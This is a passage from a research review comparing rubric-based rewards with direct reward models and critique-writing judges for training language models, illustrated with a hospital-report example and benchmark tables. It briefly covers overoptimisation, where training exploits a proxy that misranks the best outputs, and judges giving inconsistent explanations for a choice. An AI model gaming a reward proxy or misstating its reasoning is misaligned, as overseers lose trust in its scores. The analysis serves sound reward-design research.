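$$m(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt},$$

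where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original worker. The exponential makes high-scoring outputs far more common, so the average true quality after training depends mostly on whether the proxy ranks those outputs correctly. With $\beta = 0.01$, which allows a lot of drift, a perfect proxy gives an average quality of 0.99. Reversing the order of the best tenth of outputs lowers it to 0.91, while reversing the worst tenth makes no visible difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the perfect proxy gives 0.90 and the one with the best tenth reversed gives 0.89, so a short training run might not reveal the fault.

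They then compared rubrics with direct reward models, using medical questions and GPT-4.1 as the stakeholder. GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained direct reward models on those labels, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics. To refine a rubric, it looked at two answers that the current version scored highly and revised the criteria to tell them apart. Each scorer then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 judged the results against answers from Qwen3-8B:

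| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward model, pairs from the worker | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Direct reward model, pairs from a stronger model | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Direct reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the request alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one strong pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
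| Rubric refined on four strong, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The direct reward model trained on the worker's own answers beat the unrefined rubric by five points in win rate. The refined rubrics did better, especially on HealthBench, but they had several advantages. One is that GPT-4.1-mini applied them, and it is probably a more capable judge than a model built on Llama-3.1-8B.

The rubrics also drew on more comparisons than the direct reward models did. GPT-4.1 compared four pairs for each of 5,000 requests, or about 20,000 pairs in total, while the reward models learned from 5,000 labels, or 10,000 with both kinds of pair. More importantly, the stakeholder wrote the rubrics itself, while the reward models had to infer its standards from its choices. In the hospital, this would be like comparing a rubric that the manager wrote with a model trained only on which reports she picked.

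This difference in evidence also gives rubrics an advantage when the stakeholder can explain her choices. A preference label doesn't show which aspect of an answer decided the choice, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so a Bradley-Terry model has to infer this from patterns across many similar pairs. If the manager prefers a report that is both shorter and more accurate, she can say in one sentence which difference mattered. Zhang and colleagues note that others have successfully trained direct reward models on answers from stronger models, using up to 20 million examples, but specialised fields rarely have that much data.

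Even the refined rubrics were less accurate on the best answers. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the unrefined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 40.3% of the time and the best refined ones 49.2%. On pairs from the weaker base model, accuracy ranged from 66% to 70%. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. The test included only rubrics, so it doesn't show whether a direct reward model would separate excellent answers any better. Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, which study overoptimisation, also compare only refined and unrefined rubrics. They show that refinement delays the decline, but not whether the decline starts later with a rubric than with a direct reward model.

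### The same judge with and without a rubric

Using one judge in both conditions removes any difference in its size or knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| What the judge used to rate an answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
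| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer recovered about two thirds of the largest gain, so giving the judge information about a good answer accounts for much of the benefit. The score was still 31.9% when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, so spelling out what to look for seems to help even when the rubrics come from a model no stronger than the judge.

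HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it favours rubric-based rewards. The relative improvement over plain ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench, but at most 7% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The best results overall came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating, rather than from adding up separate scores.

Rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it used rubrics it had written itself. They also found that the judge from the alternating method described earlier was more accurate without rubrics (62.0%) than with rubrics from the generator it was trained with (60.8%).

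The results by category show where the damage occurs. In the next table Qwen3-8B is always the judge:

| Who wrote the rubric | Safety | Average of the other four categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 69.6% | 53.9% | 57.0% |
| Writer from *OpenRubrics* | 42.4% | 53.6% | 51.3% |
| Writer from the alternating method | 41.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.4% | 57.9% | 57.0% |

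Outside safety, rubrics from the two trained writers left average accuracy almost unchanged, while DeepSeek's rubrics raised it by four points. Nearly all the loss is in safety, where *RubricBench* also found a weakness. The averages also combine gains and losses. Rubrics from the alternating method raised accuracy on precise instructions from 30.0% to 39.4% but lowered it on mathematics from 59.0% to 51.8%.

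Yue and colleagues had a model classify samples of the failures, and they highlight missing criteria (34.2%) and rigid or misaligned criteria (24.1%). *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes similar faults, along with overlapping criteria and criteria that reward the wrong thing. A rubric therefore helps a judge only if it adds something correct that the judge would have missed. The hospital rubric may well do this, because a general model wouldn't know how much the manager dislikes a wrong figure.

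### Against models that write critiques

Liu and colleagues report that the rubric system in *OpenRubrics* beats strong reward models of similar size by 8.4 percentage points, averaging 70.1% against 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. All the similar-sized models it was compared with write out their reasoning, so the result doesn't show how it compares with direct reward models.

Zhang and colleagues list RM-R1 among the models that write criteria and then apply them, so this is partly a comparison between two ways of using a rubric. The rubric system also started from a newer model, Qwen3-8B, while the version of RM-R1 it was compared with started from Qwen2.5. A larger RM-R1, with 14 billion parameters, scored 71.7%, slightly higher than the rubric system's single-run result.

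On medical answers, JudgeLRM-7B, a critique-writing model of similar size, scored 69.9%, compared with 68.3% for the rubric system. The rubric system reached 72.9% when it took a majority vote over five judgments. Across the eleven test sets in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the best critique-writing models, with 32 billion parameters, averaged just under 66%, while ReVeR averaged 68% to 69% with 4-billion-parameter models. But ReVeR also uses a newer base model and can run code, so the difference can't be attributed to the written rubric alone.

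Liu and colleagues also used their system to train workers and compared the results with those Viswanathan and colleagues had published. Their worker averaged 48.6 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 47.9 for the one trained with Skywork. The gap was wider on IFEval, at 79.5 to 76.0. The rubric seems to matter most when a request contains explicit constraints, which fits the pattern in the checklist study.

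### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments compares a rubric system with a direct reward model on equal terms. A fair test would start from one base model and one set of preference pairs. One copy of the model would become a direct reward model, another would learn to write critiques, and a third would learn to write and apply rubrics. All three would get the same amount of compute for training and for each score. Researchers would then test them on unseen pairs and use each to train a copy of the same worker. People who had never seen the rubrics would judge the results.

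The C2 experiments described earlier came closest to a controlled comparison of learned rubrics with direct reward models, because the rubric system and the judge trained without rubrics shared a base model and preference pairs. But the rubric system used two trained models instead of one, and the experiments included no direct reward model. *ARCANE* includes no comparison with critique-writing reward models, so its results can't show whether such a model, given the same conversation with the stakeholder, would have chosen better reports than the learned rubric did.

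### Cost per score

A direct reward model reads an output once and returns a number. These models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the small ones need very little compute to run. A rubric needs a model to write the criteria and a verifier to judge the output against each one.

In the checklist study, grading two answers to each of 130,000 requests took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, or roughly ten seconds of GPU time per answer. Viswanathan and colleagues more than halved the time by sampling each score five times instead of 25, but the improvements on FollowBench became less consistent.

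Ordinary rubric scoring can be much cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026) reports about $12 in judge calls for 50 training steps with a small worker. If each step scored eight answers to each of 32 requests, scoring cost about a tenth of a cent per answer. A hospital report would cost more to score because it is longer.

Rubrics can also be faster than long critiques. Liu and colleagues measured 131 seconds for their rubric writer and judge together on 100 samples. The 7-billion-parameter versions of RRM and RM-R1 took 171 to 260 seconds, although JudgeLRM took 26. The same rubric can be used for every answer to a request, so the time spent writing it matters less as the number of answers grows.

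These differences could determine whether a company that scores millions of chat replies a day chooses a learned rubric or a direct reward model. They matter less to a hospital that compares eight reports each quarter, because the manager's time costs far more than the judge's.

### Changing a weight without retraining

Shan and Shao give control over what gets rewarded as one of their main reasons for using rubrics. If the manager's priorities change, she can edit the weights herself, whereas a direct reward model would need new labels and more training. Editing the weights does give her control over the score, but the consequences of an edit are harder to predict.

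Suppose she decides that recommendations deserve 20 points instead of 10. To make room, she takes five points from the valid Word file and five from the required sections, which every recent report has got right. She leaves the revenue totals at 20 points. The effect on the two reports from the opening section is as follows:

| | Report with correct totals | Report with wrong totals, otherwise perfect |
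|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 84 | 80 |
| Word file and sections | −10 | −10 |
| Recommendations | +5 | +10 |
| Score after the edit | 79 | 80 |

The report with wrong totals now wins, although she never changed the weight on totals. Both reports earned all the structure points, so those points didn't affect the ranking. Moving them to recommendations favoured the second report. She could catch this by rescoring old reports before approving the change, which takes a few seconds because the verifiers' scores on each row are already stored.

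The edit also changes only the score, so a worker already trained on the old weights will keep the habits it learned until it is trained further. If the worker reads the rubric before it starts, as in *ARCANE*, its next report may reflect the edit, but a change from 10 points to 20 may make little difference to what it writes. A rubric writer trained on the old preferences may return to 10 points next quarter unless someone tells it about the change.

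When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria and trained again, the worker's HealthBench score went from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In the clinical study in the previous section, adding one criterion also helped more than changing the weights. Changing which criteria are in a rubric can have at least as much effect as reweighting them, although ICW's weights did improve trained workers.

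Researchers or models made all these changes, so they don't show whether a stakeholder can get the result she intends. The evidence here that people understand the rubrics they approve is similarly weak. Shan and Shao argue that people can understand rubrics because they can read them, and *ARCANE* relies on its researchers' own inspection. A simple test would be to show the manager an edited rubric and pairs of old reports, then ask her which report in each pair now scores higher. If she expected the report with correct totals to score higher in the example above, she would have misunderstood the rubric despite reading every row correctly.

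A readable score can also mislead people about how the judge reached it. In the earlier example, a judge gave two incompatible explanations for one choice. Critiques and rubric rows both have this weakness when a language model does the checking. A code check of the revenue totals avoids this problem because anyone can rerun it and see why it failed.

### What a direct reward model can capture

The manager may prefer one report to another without being able to say why. A rubric can't include a preference that nobody has put into words, but a direct reward model can learn it from her choices. In a possible example from the checklist study, a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense". One answer described a forest so dense that sunlight could hardly reach the ground, and the other only mentioned dense vegetation. The checklist judge gave the answers 97.3 and 96.6, while the Skywork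 reward model gave them 33.1 and 8.0.

Viswanathan and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models are too sensitive to wording. But the first sentence illustrates the word's meaning better, and a teacher might well prefer it. We would have to ask the person who wanted the sentence to know whether Skywork's scores reflect a real difference in quality or something irrelevant.

Direct reward models can also represent interactions that a weighted sum cannot, such as the manager's dislike of recommendations based on wrong totals. A neural network can learn this interaction, but only if its training data includes enough pairs that show it. For the manager, a report with wrong totals has a utility of 0.1 without recommendations and 0.0 with them. If a Bradley-Terry model with a scale of 5 describes her choices, she picks the better of the two only about 62% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting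 her preference statistically would require about a hundred such pairs. She could explain the preference in one sentence, and someone could then add a conditional criterion to the rubric.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that any finite, fixed set of evaluation criteria fails to capture some true reward function. They use this to argue against single-number rewards, but as stated, the proof applies at least as much to a rubric, which is a finite set of criteria.

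The same flexibility lets a direct reward model learn things the manager wouldn't endorse, such as a bias toward longer reports, and there is no rubric row she can find and delete to remove it. A rubric based only on what she says she wants avoids this bias, although the judge that applies the rubric may have it too.

### When to use each, and how to combine them

A direct reward model makes most sense when thousands of people have already compared similar outputs, the qualities that matter are hard to describe, and the system needs to score a very large number of outputs. Choosing a pleasant style for a general chatbot is a good example. Rubrics are better for tasks with explicit requirements, few labels and a stakeholder who may need to dispute a score. The hospital report is much closer to this second kind of task. The manager might compare a few dozen reports in a year, far too few to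 train a reward model from scratch, and code can check the part of the report she cares about most.

Critique-writing models are useful when requests vary too much for anyone to approve the criteria in advance. They also avoid holding a judge to a bad rubric, which was the main danger in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. As a compromise, Yue and colleagues propose Eval-Skill, which writes one reusable guide for each type of task and puts it in the judge's prompt. The guide contains principles and a procedure for comparing answers. Using 100 labelled cases per task type, Eval-Skill raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%.

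Those cases came from the same benchmark as the test, so the rise in safety accuracy from 69.6% to 93.3% may be partly due to the judge learning that benchmark's definition of safe from the guide. For a single stakeholder, this specialisation would help. The hospital could write one guide from the manager's past decisions, including the rule that recommendations don't help when the totals are wrong, and keep a short rubric for whatever is new each quarter.

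Another hybrid keeps the criteria but learns how to combine their scores. The verifiers score each row, and a small model is trained to turn those scores into an overall score that matches the manager's choices, as compositional preference models do with their fixed features. Adding a term for correct totals and recommendations occurring together would handle the interaction above. The manager could still read a model with nine rows and one extra term, but she would need to have labelled enough reports to fit it.

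The hospital could also use code to reject any report with wrong totals and an existing direct reward model to help choose among the rest. That model was trained on other people's preferences, so it shouldn't decide the final choice. But if the model and the rubric give their highest scores to different reports, the manager can read both reports. If she prefers the one the model scored highest and can say why, her reason may be a criterion that the rubric lacks.
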